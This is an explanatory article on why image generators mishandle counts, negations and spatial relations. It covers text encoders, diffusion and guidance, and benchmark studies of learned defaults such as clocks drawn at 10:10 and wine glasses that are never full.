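# Why generative image models fail to follow counting and negation instructions

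## How a written prompt steers a generated picture

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a machine-learning system that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Current generators produce convincing photographs and posters from a sentence or two, yet they sometimes fail to follow simple requests that are easy to check. In early 2025, a user of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT reported that the prompt "Generate a photo of an empty room with absolutely NO elephants" had produced a picture with elephants in it. The linguistics blog Language Log soon covered the case in *Another elephant in the room* (2025).

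One of the blog's readers suspected a fake, and others tried the request. One typed the same prompt into Microsoft Copilot and got a room with a tiny elephant in the middle. When the reader complained, Copilot returned an apology and a second room with a bigger elephant. Another reader objected four times before Copilot produced an empty room, with an elephant visible through the window. But a user who raised the same request on OpenAI's own forum, in a thread titled *Why Can't ChatGPT*, conceded that "sometimes it works". A generator draws a new picture each time, so one failure is weak evidence of how often it fails on a given prompt.

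The elephant request belongs to one of three kinds of instruction that generators often get wrong. A numeric instruction says how many things there should be, as in "exactly twelve cups". A negated instruction rules something out, as in "no elephant" or "a desk without a lamp". A relational instruction describes how things are arranged or interact, such as a cup to the left of a book or a mouse chasing a cat. A request for a clock at 2:35 is also relational, because the positions of the hands show the time (generators tend to draw 10:10 instead). Each of these requirements is a constraint, which a viewer can check by looking at the picture, and all the constraints in a request make up its specification.

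One short prompt can combine a count, an absence and a position. The blogger Will Keleher tests every new generator by asking for a spider silhouette missing its left front leg, which implies seven legs in total. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, he reported that OpenAI's April 2026 model had come closest so far, but it left out the wrong leg.

### From words to vectors

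A generator computes with numbers, so its first component, the text encoder, turns the prompt into numbers. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. Each vector depends on context, so the one for "elephants" can differ after "no" and after "two". The word "no" can therefore affect the picture both through its own vector and by changing the vectors of other words.

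Developers have used several kinds of encoder. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open-weight generators (their parameters are free to download), use the text half of CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP to give an image and its own caption similar vectors, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. Google's Imagen uses T5, a language model trained on text alone to fill in missing passages. Stable Diffusion 3 combines CLIP and T5. Some newer systems use a full language model; Alibaba's Qwen-Image, for example, encodes the prompt with one that also takes images as input. The choice matters because the rest of the generator normally has no other access to the prompt, so if two prompts produce nearly the same vectors, the pictures will hardly differ either.

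Chat products may rewrite the user's prompt before any of this happens. When the elephant post appeared, ChatGPT still passed picture requests to a separate generator, DALL·E. Lambert (2025) explains in *GPT-4o's images and lessons from native input-output multimodality* that the language model GPT-4o first rewrote the prompt to make it more detailed. Lambert names unwanted elephants as a problem that this arrangement made harder to trace. The fault could lie in the rewritten prompt or in the drawing, and the user saw only the finished picture.

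### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion, Imagen and later versions of DALL·E are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) concisely describes the procedure.

In training, the program takes a picture x from the data and mixes it with an array of random numbers ε:

z = αx + σε, where α² + σ² = 1

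The mixture z is mostly noise when σ is large and mostly picture when σ is small. The network receives z, the noise level σ and, in a text-to-image model, the caption's vectors. It must predict ε, the noise that went in. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and true noise, averaged over many pictures and noise levels.

To generate a new picture, the program begins with an array that is nothing but random numbers, the starting noise. The network predicts the noise in it, and from that prediction the program computes an estimate of the finished picture:

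estimated x = (z − σ × predicted ε) / α

This estimate is blurry at first, so the program moves only part of the way towards it, which gives an array with slightly less noise. It then repeats the prediction from that array. After some tens of steps, the estimate becomes the finished picture. The early steps largely determine the layout, and the later ones add texture and edges. Stable Diffusion runs this process on a compressed version of the image, and a separate decoder expands the result into pixels.

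A seed number fixes the random numbers used to generate a picture, so the same seed, prompt and settings produce the same picture again. Changing the seed produces a different picture, often with a different arrangement of objects. This is usually why a diffusion model fails a prompt on one attempt and satisfies it on the next.

The words enter at every step, through an operation called attention. The network treats the unfinished picture as a grid of regions, each with its own vector. From the vector of a region i it computes a query q, and from the vector of each token j it computes a key k and a value v. All of these are again lists of numbers, and training determines how the network derives them. The region then receives a weighted mixture of the values:

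weight of token j for region i = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens in the prompt. The better a key fits the query, the larger the weight. For the prompt "a red cup beside a blue book", a region where a cup is forming should give most of its weight to "cup" and "red". If it gives weight to "blue" instead, the cup may come out blue. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so attention has no separate operation for subtracting a word. The model can represent exclusion only through the contents of the vectors and what later layers do with them.

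Regions also exchange information with one another, through the same attention operation that connects them to the words. Counts and relations depend on this exchange because no single region contains all twelve cups or a whole chase. Many recent diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion 3, put words and regions into one sequence, where each can attend to all the others.

### Guidance

With this machinery alone, a diffusion model tends to follow its prompt only loosely. Most systems therefore use guidance, a sampling method that strengthens the prompt's pull. Ho and Salimans devised the common version. During training, the program replaces the conditioning information with an empty marker in a random share of cases, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation the program obtains both predictions and combines them. In the form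 that appears in *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* (2022), the rule is:

guided prediction = prediction without the prompt + w × (prediction with the prompt − prediction without the prompt)

The bracket holds the difference that the prompt makes, and w sets how much of that difference to apply. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the rule gives back the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1, the program overshoots: it moves further in the direction of the prompt than the network's own prediction would take it. Suppose that for one entry in the array the network predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a w that is smaller by one.)

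Overshooting helps because the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt points towards pictures from which the prompt would be easy to guess. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt given a picture is proportional to the probability of the picture given the prompt, divided by the probability of the picture in general. Ho and Salimans illustrate the effect of guidance with three overlapping clouds of points, each standing for one class. As guidance grows stronger, each cloud moves away from the other two and shrinks. Individual pictures become better and more recognisable, but the set becomes less varied. Ho and Salimans note that the Bayesian reading holds exactly only for perfect predictions; with a real network, the difference need not correspond to any classifier.

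The experiments in "Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" used class labels, such as a breed of dog, which contain no numbers or negations. Text-to-image systems replace the label with a whole encoded sentence, and the guidance weight w multiplies everything that the sentence changes in the model's prediction. Because w is a single number, raising it can't strengthen the effect of "no" separately from the effect of "elephants". If the encoded prompt makes elephants more likely than an empty prompt does, a larger w tends to make them more likely still.

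### Autoregressive and hybrid generators

An autoregressive generator builds a picture in the way a language model builds a sentence. It represents the image as a sequence of tokens, each standing for a small patch or a piece of compressed image, and predicts them one after another from the prompt and the tokens already in place. The probability of the whole picture is the product of these single predictions:

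p(picture | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | t₁, prompt) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂, prompt) × …

An autoregressive generator doesn't start from noise; its randomness comes from picking each token from the predicted probabilities. In the plain version of the method, the program doesn't change a token after placing it, whereas a diffusion model revises the entire picture at every step. The approach predates its recent popularity, and heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* names Google's Parti, from 2022, and LlamaGen as forerunners. In a hybrid generator, an autoregressive model lays out the picture in compressed form and a diffusion model renders the pixels.

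Companies have only partly disclosed how the leading closed systems work. On 25 March 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o's built-in image generation the default in ChatGPT. In an addendum to the model's system card, a document on its risks and safeguards, OpenAI (2025) stated that DALL·E was a diffusion model and that the new generator was autoregressive. OpenAI also hinted at a hybrid in its launch announcement, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), where one sample picture shows a whiteboard diagram running from tokens through a transformer (the type of network behind language models) and a diffusion stage to pixels. Lambert's account of the "best guesses" at the time fits this diagram. In that account, GPT-4o first draws a rough image patch by patch, from top left to bottom right, and a diffusion model then starts from that image instead of from random noise. The diagram is weak evidence, though,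 and OpenAI has not published a full description.

OpenAI has disclosed less about its later models. When ChatGPT Images 2.0 came out in April 2026, the company declined to tell reporters what kind of model it was, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning and web search, but doesn't explain how the picture itself is generated. The card for version 2.5 describes the training data in general terms and leaves out the architecture. Version 2.6 followed on 4 November 2026 with two models for developers, GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst. By then people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

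Google's image models are nicknamed Nano Banana. For Nano Banana Pro, the architecture entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) refers to Gemini 3 Pro, the general model it is built on. Gemini 3 Pro is a mixture-of-experts transformer, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, as TechTalks' *Google's Nano Banana Pro might be the 'ChatGPT moment'* (2025) notes. The card for the faster Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, from February 2026, refers to Gemini 3 Flash, whose own card refers to Gemini 3 Pro and lists text as its only output. These cards identify the underlying language models but don't explain how they produce images, though according to The Decoder, Google says Nano Banana Pro reasons about the scene before rendering, checking details such as lighting and camera angle. Researchers who want to look inside a generator therefore have to use open-weight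 models, and their findings apply to GPT-Image or Nano Banana only by inference.

### Scoring a picture

Researchers measure how often a generator follows its instructions by comparing its pictures with their prompts, which they can do in three ways. The first is to ask people either to check a particular constraint, such as the number of cups, or to choose the better of two pictures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) relies mainly on such paired choices, converted into Elo ratings like those used for chess players. These preferences reflect beauty as well as accuracy, so a high rating does not show that a picture contains the right number of cups. The second way is to run an object detector, a program that draws a labelled box around each object it recognises, and then count the boxes or compare their positions. The third is to use a judge model, a vision-language model that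 takes both images and text and answers questions about the picture. Another language model may have written those questions from the prompt. Judge models can handle almost any wording, but they make errors of their own, some of them similar to the generators' errors.

GenEval, a widely used test, scores generated pictures with an object detector. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) wrote its prompts by filling fixed templates, such as "a photo of [NUMBER] [OBJECT]s", with the names of 80 everyday kinds of object. For a counting prompt, a picture passes if the number of boxes the detector draws equals the number in the prompt. The detector at first reported too many doubtful objects in these pictures, so the researchers raised its confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 for counting alone. For positions, their program compares the centres of the two objects' boxes. In a comparison with 6,000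 human annotations of 1,200 images, GenEval's results matched the annotators' judgements 83% of the time, while two annotators matched each other 88% of the time. On counting, its agreement with people was 22 points higher than that of CLIPScore, an older measure that compares the CLIP vectors of prompt and picture.

GenEval's counting prompts ask for only two, three or four objects, and none of its six tasks contains a negation. The detector also had trouble with overlapping objects of the same kind, because it may merge two of them into one box. There are far more chances for this error in a picture of twelve cups than in a picture of three.

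## Learned defaults: when the usual picture replaces the requested one

A pass rate like GenEval's shows how many pictures failed, but not what the failures have in common. If a user asks for a clock at 2:35 and then for one at 6:50, both clocks may come out at 10:10. That time is a learned default, the version of a subject that a model draws when the prompt doesn't specify one. Every clock has to show some time, so a default is a failure only when the prompt asks for something else.

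Other faults can also produce a wrong clock. A generator with poor control over the hands makes random errors, perhaps 2:50 on one attempt and 7:10 on the next. A generator that is unable to draw a clock at 2:35 will fail however the user conveys the time, even with an example picture. Generators also occasionally copy a single training image, reproducing its dial, background and lighting together. A default repeats only the time, so a wristwatch, a kitchen clock and a brass alarm clock can look nothing alike and still all show 10:10.

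A researcher can detect a default by varying the requested value and comparing the errors. The model has a default if its errors cluster on one value regardless of the request, and it also produces that value when the prompt doesn't specify one. Clocks are well suited to this test because a viewer can check the picture from the angles of the two hands.

### Clocks at 10:10

Advertisers have photographed watches at 10:10 for decades. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, measured how strongly generators reproduce the pose and what it takes to change it. On 7 October 2026, Cazzaniga sent prompts to 52 models on Magnific, a commercial platform that offers generators from many companies. Every picture had to contain three identical clocks in a row, which were wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks. The description of the clocks stayed the same throughout, and only the request about the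 time changed:

- The first version of the prompt named no time.
- The second gave the times in digits: 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20.
- The third described the hands in words, with an hour hand "seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3", for example, and a minute hand exactly at the 7.
- The fourth added a reference image to those words, a plain diagram of three dials with their hands in the right places. A script drew it, not a generator.

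Two AI models read the position of every hand without being told which generator had made the picture or what time the prompt had requested. Their classifications matched for 96% of the dials, and a third model or Cazzaniga classified the rest. A dial was correct if its minute hand was within five minutes of the target and its hour hand within 0.6 of an hour. A picture passed only if all three dials were correct.

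When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures from the 52 models. Cazzaniga then ran the other versions on the 20 current models. All three clocks were right in 34% of pictures with digits, 30% with the hands described in words and 75% with the reference diagram. The difference between digits and words could be chance. The 75% covers only 18 models because two don't accept a general reference image; the figure for those 18 with digits was 38%.

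When the prompt gave the time in digits, 309 of 540 dials were wrong, and 136 of those showed 10:10. Hands placed at random would fall within Cazzaniga's limits for 10:10 only about 1% of the time, so the errors were concentrated at that time. But more than half of the wrong dials showed other times, including 26 on which the hour and minute hands were swapped. The 10:10 default accounts for a large part of the clock failures, and poor control over the hands accounts for much of the rest.

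Individual models differed widely, as these results from Magnific show:

| Model | Dials at 10:10 with no time requested (of 27) | Pictures right with digits (of 9) | With words (of 9) | With reference (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
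| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Krea 2 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT 2.5 Sunburst and Flare, two variants of OpenAI's GPT-Image 2.5, drew every requested time. They did so again when Cazzaniga repeated the test on a second platform, Higgsfield, with twice as many pictures per model. By contrast, Black Forest Labs' Flux.2 Max and Flux.2 Pro set every dial to 10:10 when prompted with text alone.

A model with a strong default can still follow the prompt. ByteDance's Seedream 5 Pro drew 10:10 on 24 of 27 dials when the prompt named no time, yet it got every picture right when the times were given in digits. Ideogram 4.5 seldom drew 10:10 unprompted but never got three clocks right from text, so its main problem is probably something other than a default.

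The reference diagram helps show whether a model is defaulting to 10:10 or is unable to draw other times. Microsoft's MAI Image 2.5 set every dial to 10:10 when given only text. It got all nine pictures right with the diagram attached, so it was able to draw the requested times. Krea 2 failed even with the diagram. In six pictures from an earlier trial run, the requested time appeared as text on the dial, for example in the date window, while the hands stayed at 10:10.

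Attaching a simple drawing is therefore more likely to work than rewording the request. It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the angles, because some models also copied the diagram's flat look, and a plainer dial may be easier to draw or easier for the AI readers to read. No person has checked the dials on which the two readers agreed, and models that read pictures also tend to give the usual answer.

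A month later, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) tested many more target times in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*. They prompted four older open-weight models (Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1) for all 48 quarter-hours in 20 visual styles. Fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within 6° of the target, which is one minute for the minute hand. The average error per hand was about 90°, which is consistent with either random error or a default, because randomly placed hands and a clock stuck at 10:10 would both average 90° on these targets.

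The distribution of times on the dials can distinguish them. Güzelant and colleagues found that 10:10 was the most common readable time for four generators, although the requested times varied. It appeared on 33.7% of readable clocks from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 26.2% from Flux.1, 48.0% from Flux.2 and 47.0% from Google's Nano Banana. The Nano Banana figure comes from 100 pictures, and the others from 1,000 each. Clocks from xAI's Grok also clustered near 10:10, and some other models tended to draw times in the 10 o'clock region. Models made similar errors with fractions of round objects. When asked for 25% of a pizza, they often drew a whole pizza or a conventional slice. Across all the requested fractions, the correlation between the amounts requested and drawn was close to zero.

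Güzelant and colleagues also tried to fix the fault in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They computed the sine and cosine of each hand's angle, converted these numbers into vectors and put them in the prompt in place of the written time. After training on about 10,400 clocks, the model placed both hands within 6° of the target in 63% to 78% of pictures, depending on which automatic clock reader checked them. Fine-tuning with the time written as ordinary text left accuracy below 1%, even though 10:10 was less common in the training set than the average time. A fairly small amount of balanced data was therefore not enough to make the model follow the written time.

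### Guidance and the odds of a default

Since guidance strengthens the prompt's pull, turning it up might seem an obvious remedy. A simplified calculation shows when it should work. Suppose a clock can show only 10:10 or 2:35. Before the prompt has any effect, the model favours 10:10 by some prior odds. The prompt fits a clock at 2:35 better than one at 10:10 by some factor, the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule divides the prior odds by this ratio, and guidance of strength w raises the ratio to the power w:

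odds of 10:10 against 2:35 = prior odds / (likelihood ratio)^w

Suppose the prior odds are 100 to 1 in favour of 10:10 and the likelihood ratio is 20 to 1 in favour of 2:35. At w = 1 the odds are 100/20, or 5 to 1 for 10:10, so five pictures out of six show the default time. At w = 2 the odds are 100/20² = 100/400, or 4 to 1 for 2:35, so four pictures out of five show the requested time. The two times are equally likely at w = log 100 / log 20, or about 1.54.

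The likelihood ratio matters far more than the prior odds. If the encoded prompt fits both clocks equally well, the ratio is 1, and guidance can't help because 1 to any power is still 1. Güzelant and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL at w = 7.5, which would turn even a ratio of 2 to 1 into 181 to 1, enough to overcome prior odds of 100 to 1. Both models still got fewer than 1% of clocks right. If the formula is roughly valid for them, the written time had almost no effect on which clock they were likely to draw.

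Guided sampling only approximates the distribution that the formula describes, even if the network's predictions are perfect. This is because the program combines the network's two predictions separately at every noise level.

### Full wine glasses and empty shelves

A popular test of defaults is to request a picture of a wine glass filled to the brim. Most photographs of wine show a glass that is far from full, and generators tend to draw it that way too. In July 2025, Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses* compared several models on the prompt "completely full wine glass". Flux and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed. GPT-4o did better than DALL·E 3, drawing glasses that were almost full and sometimes full to the brim. A Reddit user had noticed the improvement soon after GPT-4o's image tool came out that spring, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s new image-generation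 tool is impressive*.

In the forum thread *Why Can't ChatGPT*, one user explained the default by noting that restaurants don't fill wine glasses to the brim, because nobody could drink from them without spilling, whereas people usually fill mugs to the top. An unintended result at Rapidata fits this explanation. During one training run, the glasses became completely full, but the liquid came to look like beer. The default seems to apply to wine in a wine glass rather than to drinking glasses in general.

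Few photographs of full wine glasses exist to retrain Stable Diffusion on, so Rapidata, which sells human feedback on AI output, had the model generate 12,800 pairs of pictures and asked either people or GPT-4o to choose the better of each pair. It then trained the model to produce pictures more like the preferred ones. Both sets of choices led to fuller glasses. With GPT-4o's choices, the glasses also began to look less natural and run past the edge of the picture, because GPT-4o often failed to detect when a glass was cut off.

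Evidence on more recent models is anecdotal. The software company Mew Design shared a Nano Banana Pro picture of a full wine glass beside a clock at 11:15 and said the model had aced the test. One good picture doesn't show how often the model succeeds, though. On Cazzaniga's harder task of drawing three clocks at once, when the prompt gave the times in digits, the same model got none of nine pictures right on Magnific and 3 of 18 on Higgsfield. A user's post titled *Follow Up* reports that Nano Banana 2, asked for a "full glass of wine", produced a glass that still had space at the top.

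That user conceded that most restaurants would call such a glass full, so the wine glass is a less exact test than the clock unless the prompt defines "full". OpenRouter's *Media benchmarks* includes a version in which the surface of the wine must be level with the rim. Its stated purpose is to test whether a model follows "the prompt or the prior".

Photographs usually show kitchen shelves stocked, and generators often fill them even when the prompt asks for an empty shelf. In *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems*, Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram (2025) assembled 200 prompts for everyday objects that should be empty or lack some usual item, such as a table without a vase. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Stable Diffusion 1.5 satisfied 38% of the prompts, while the newer Flux.1 Dev satisfied only 19%.

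Chen and colleagues then used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate pictures of empty objects, filtered out the failures with GPT-4o-mini, and fine-tuned five models on the remaining 7,600 pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.5's score rose from 38% to 54%, and Flux.1 Dev's from 19% to 56%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had drawn the training pictures itself, so it must already have been able to draw empty objects, but did so too rarely. GPT-4o-mini both selected the training pictures and graded the results, which may have inflated the gains, but a separate automatic measure also improved, by 17 points on average.

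### Prompts that contradict the usual context

Defaults also extend to things the prompt doesn't mention. A polar bear usually appears with snow and a duck with water, which causes trouble when the prompt places the animal somewhere else. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) calls this a contextual contradiction, which arises when a model associates one concept in the prompt with something that conflicts with another. In the paper's example, the prompt "A butterfly is in a bee's hive" often produces a butterfly on a flower. An artist could draw the requested scene, unlike a girl who smiles and frowns at the same time.

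Huberman and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention weights. In pictures of "a howling wolf", the word "howling" strongly influenced the region where a moon appeared, though the prompt mentioned no moon. With "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" influenced the region around the hand, but "writing" had larger weights there, and the model drew her with a pen.

The order of the denoising steps makes such associations hard to undo. For "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the first steps produced a night scene with a moon, and the later steps could not turn night into day. So Huberman and colleagues changed the prompt partway through. They used GPT-4o to find conflicts in the request and write substitute prompts for the early steps. The wolf and the bat began as a dog and a bird, which go well with daylight. Once the layout had formed, the program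 switched to the original prompt, and the two animals turned into a wolf and a bat under a midday sky. The choice of substitute matters. When the bat began as a rat, the layout contained nothing in the air, and the result was a sitting wolf with bat wings.

GPT-4o also graded the pictures, and the researchers converted its grades to a scale of 20 to 100. Flux.1 Dev scored 93 on simple, ordinary prompts and 57 on a set of 40 contradictory ones. Substitute prompts raised its contradictory-prompt score to 66 and Stable Diffusion 3's from 57.5 to 65. A rival method, which learns a separate guidance weight for each step, scored 58. On these prompts, changing the words at the right moment helped more than adjusting the guidance weights. In paired comparisons, human participants judged the new method's picture closer to the original prompt than plain Flux.1 Dev's 81% of the time.

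Substitute prompts could not produce a white glove with six fingers, an upside-down bouquet or an empty swimming pool. Huberman and colleagues attribute a third of the failures they analysed to the underlying generator, and nearly all the others to a poor choice of substitute. Their method works through text alone, so it can't supply a quantity or orientation that the generator doesn't draw reliably from text. Cazzaniga's diagram avoids that limit for clock hands by showing their orientation directly.

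### When the prompt means nothing to the model

Generators draw a clock at 10:10 in response to a familiar word, but they also have stock pictures for prompts that contain nothing familiar. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) studied these pictures in Midjourney, a commercial generator popular with artists, in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*. They define default images as pictures that closely resemble one another although their prompts are unrelated. Despite the similar name, default images differ from learned defaults in that a whole scene recurs, with no evident connection to the request.

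The researchers wrote 130 prompts that were unlikely to appear in Midjourney's training data, including invented names, misspelt words, web addresses and words in Finnish and Tagalog. They generated four pictures for each prompt in version 6.1 with a fixed seed, then sorted the 520 results by eye. Ten motifs recurred, including a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat, which the researchers named "Lady-Birdhead".

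Changing the seed changed which default image appeared, and adding familiar words to the prompt usually removed it. Clocks behave differently, because a familiar word triggers the default. Someone who gets Lady-Birdhead can therefore rephrase the request in more familiar words, but someone who gets 10:10 has usually used ordinary words already.

To find out whether this happens in normal use, Simonen and colleagues collected 757,728 Midjourney pictures that people had made with short prompts between July 2022 and March 2025. They grouped pictures with similar CLIP vectors and discarded groups whose prompts shared words or meanings. Just under 5% of the pictures remained, in 4,715 groups. These are only candidates for default images, and the figure applies only to prompts of 25 characters or fewer, which constrain the model least. The researchers attribute default images to gaps in the training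 data, but they could check only public image collections because Midjourney doesn't disclose what it trained on.

Newer systems may not fall back on unrelated scenes so readily. *When AI Refuses to Dream* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes an informal experiment with random numbers and strings of characters as prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced photographs with no visible link to the input, such as a container ship and a robotic bee in a snowy forest. Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) and OpenAI's gpt-image-2 mostly drew the string itself. In seven trials with nine-digit numbers, Gemini put the digits on an old metal object every time, such as a brass door plate, a key or a rusty licence plate. Long strings tended to appear as glowing text on a computer screen. Gonzalez notes that such strings appear in these places in real photographs, which makes the brass plate a learned default of the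 same kind as 10:10. Even when Gonzalez asked Gemini to use the number purely as inspiration, it still wrote the digits on something.

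## Exact counts: how accuracy falls as the number grows

A number in a prompt usually specifies a quantity rather than text to draw in the image. "Twelve cups" means twelve separate objects, so a generator that draws eleven is wrong, but close. Drawing exactly twelve is therefore a different ability from drawing roughly twelve. Handling quantity words is a third ability, since "a few cups" has no single right answer and "no cups" means there should be none. A generator can be good at one of these and poor at the others.

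### From one to ten

In *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*, Kajić, Wiles and colleagues (2024) introduced GeckoNum, a set of 1,386 prompts that tests exact numbers and quantity words separately. They used it to test 12 models from the DALL·E, Midjourney, Imagen, Muse and Stable Diffusion families. Five people examined each picture without seeing its prompt. For exact-number prompts, they typed how many objects they saw, and the most common answer became the picture's count.

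DALL·E 3 did best, with the right number of objects in 45% of its pictures, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 did worst, with 20%. On the simplest prompts, which contained only a number and a noun, such as "7 kangaroos", DALL·E 3's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points from one object to two, by 9 from two to three and by 23 from three to four, a total of 50 points.

Accuracy also depended on the prompt's wording. With small numbers, ten of the twelve models were more accurate when the prompt spelled the number out ("three" instead of "3"), and nine were more accurate with common nouns than with rare ones. A model that represented "three" abstractly would draw three objects equally reliably in all these cases.

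For quantity words, the annotators chose the description that best fitted the picture. DALL·E 3's pictures matched the prompt 49% of the time and Midjourney v6's 35%. The other ten models scored between 20% and 34%, and guessing would score about 25%. In prompts about one kind of object, 11 of the 12 models did best with "many", which a wide range of numbers can satisfy. All 12 did worst with "no". DALL·E 3 consistently failed to draw a watermelon with no seeds or a cake with no candles. In prompts about two kinds of object, most models did worse with "as many bottles as apples" than with "more bottles than apples", probably because equality requires two matching counts. GeckoNum also tests parts of objects, with prompts such as one apple and half of another. Models scored between 41% and 51% on these prompts, and answering the yes-or-no questions at random would score 50%.

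Exact counting has improved since then, mostly for small numbers. Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) reports 58.6% on GeckoNum's exact-number prompts, 12 points more than DALL·E 3. A year later, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, ran the simplest prompts on several newer models and counted the objects by hand. These are the percentages of pictures with exactly the requested number:

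| Model (2025) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 92.5 | 71 | 57.5 | 55 | 57.5 | 65 | 12.5 |
| Flux.1 Pro | 82.5 | 76 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 37.5 | 20 | 52.5 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO | 97.5 | 95 | 44 | 30 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Ideogram 2 | 61 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

GPT-4o made no errors up to three objects and few at four, so its accuracy began to fall later than DALL·E 3's. The Stable Diffusion model in the table had received extra training with Flow-GRPO, a method that rewards correct pictures, in this case ones with small counts. It was right 95% of the time at four objects, 44% at five and 2.5% at seven, so it didn't learn a procedure that works for larger counts.

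GenEval tests counts only up to four objects, the range where models have improved most. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) compiles counting scores of 39% for SDXL, 85% for GPT-Image-1 and 89% for Qwen-Image.

### Rewording the request

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (Guo, Huo and colleagues, 2025) extended the range to 15 objects and tested 15 models. Each model generated four images per prompt and passed if people judged that at least one had the right number of objects. Even under this generous rule, the best model, Imagen 3, passed only 43% of the prompts. Pass rates were roughly 60% to 80% for one to five objects and 10% to 30% for six to ten. For 11 to 15 objects, nearly every model was below 10%.

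If each of the four attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − p)⁴. A pass rate of 10% then corresponds to a p of about 2.6%, or one correct picture in 38, so someone who needs a picture of 13 chairs may have to generate dozens of images.

People often draw a large group by breaking it into smaller ones, so Guo and colleagues tried the same approach in the prompt. They reworded each request in four ways, and the average pass rate across the models fell every time from its original 42%:

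- It fell to 26% when the prompt gave the number as a product, such as "3 times 4 watermelons".
- It fell to 23% when the prompt gave the number as a sum.
- It fell to 34% when the prompt asked for a grid.
- It fell to 20% when the prompt described the objects' positions.

Adobe's Firefly 3 dropped from 42% to 10% when the prompt gave the number as a product. One likely reason is that "3 times 4" contains two numbers, neither of which is the number of watermelons to draw. Kajić and colleagues had already found that prompts with several numbers were harder than prompts with one. Some of the rewordings were also clumsy, such as "1 times 13" for 13 objects. The experiment rules out these four rewordings as general remedies, but a different wording might still help.

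### From one to a hundred

The largest test so far is Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues' *NumBench* (2026). It has 640,000 prompts that cover 1,600 kinds of object and every number from 1 to 100. Half of the prompts ask for one kind of object and half for two. Some prompts leave the layout unspecified, while others ask for a grid, a scene or a random scatter. Some prompts also ask for flaws such as blurred or merged objects.

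NumBench's score measures how close a picture comes to the requested number, not whether it is exactly right. For one kind of object, the formula is:

score = 1 − |counted − requested| / requested

Negative values count as zero. A picture with eight objects instead of ten scores 0.8, so an average of 0.692 doesn't mean that 69% of the pictures were correct. The count comes from three object detectors, and each detection adds its confidence score to the count rather than a full 1. If each of ten cups is detected with 80% confidence, the count is eight, so a correct picture of ten cups also scores 0.8.

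Wadhwa and colleagues tested nine systems. Four of them, which the researchers ran themselves, processed the full set of prompts. These are their average scores for one kind of object:

| System | 1–25 | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountGen | .692 | .485 | .311 | .129 |
| Bounded Attention | .623 | .442 | .284 | .110 |
| Flux.2 Dev | .560 | .367 | .231 | .081 |
| SDXL | .553 | .360 | .222 | .076 |

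CountGen and Bounded Attention are research methods that give a generator extra control over the number or placement of objects. They help most with small numbers, but CountGen's score still falls by 81% from the lowest number range to the highest. The other five systems were commercial and received 3,200 of the prompts. None reached .75 in the lowest range or exceeded .16 in the highest.

The commercial results are partly out of date. Wadhwa and colleagues collected OpenAI's pictures in January and February 2025, so they come from DALL·E 3, not from GPT-4o's built-in generator or any GPT-Image model.

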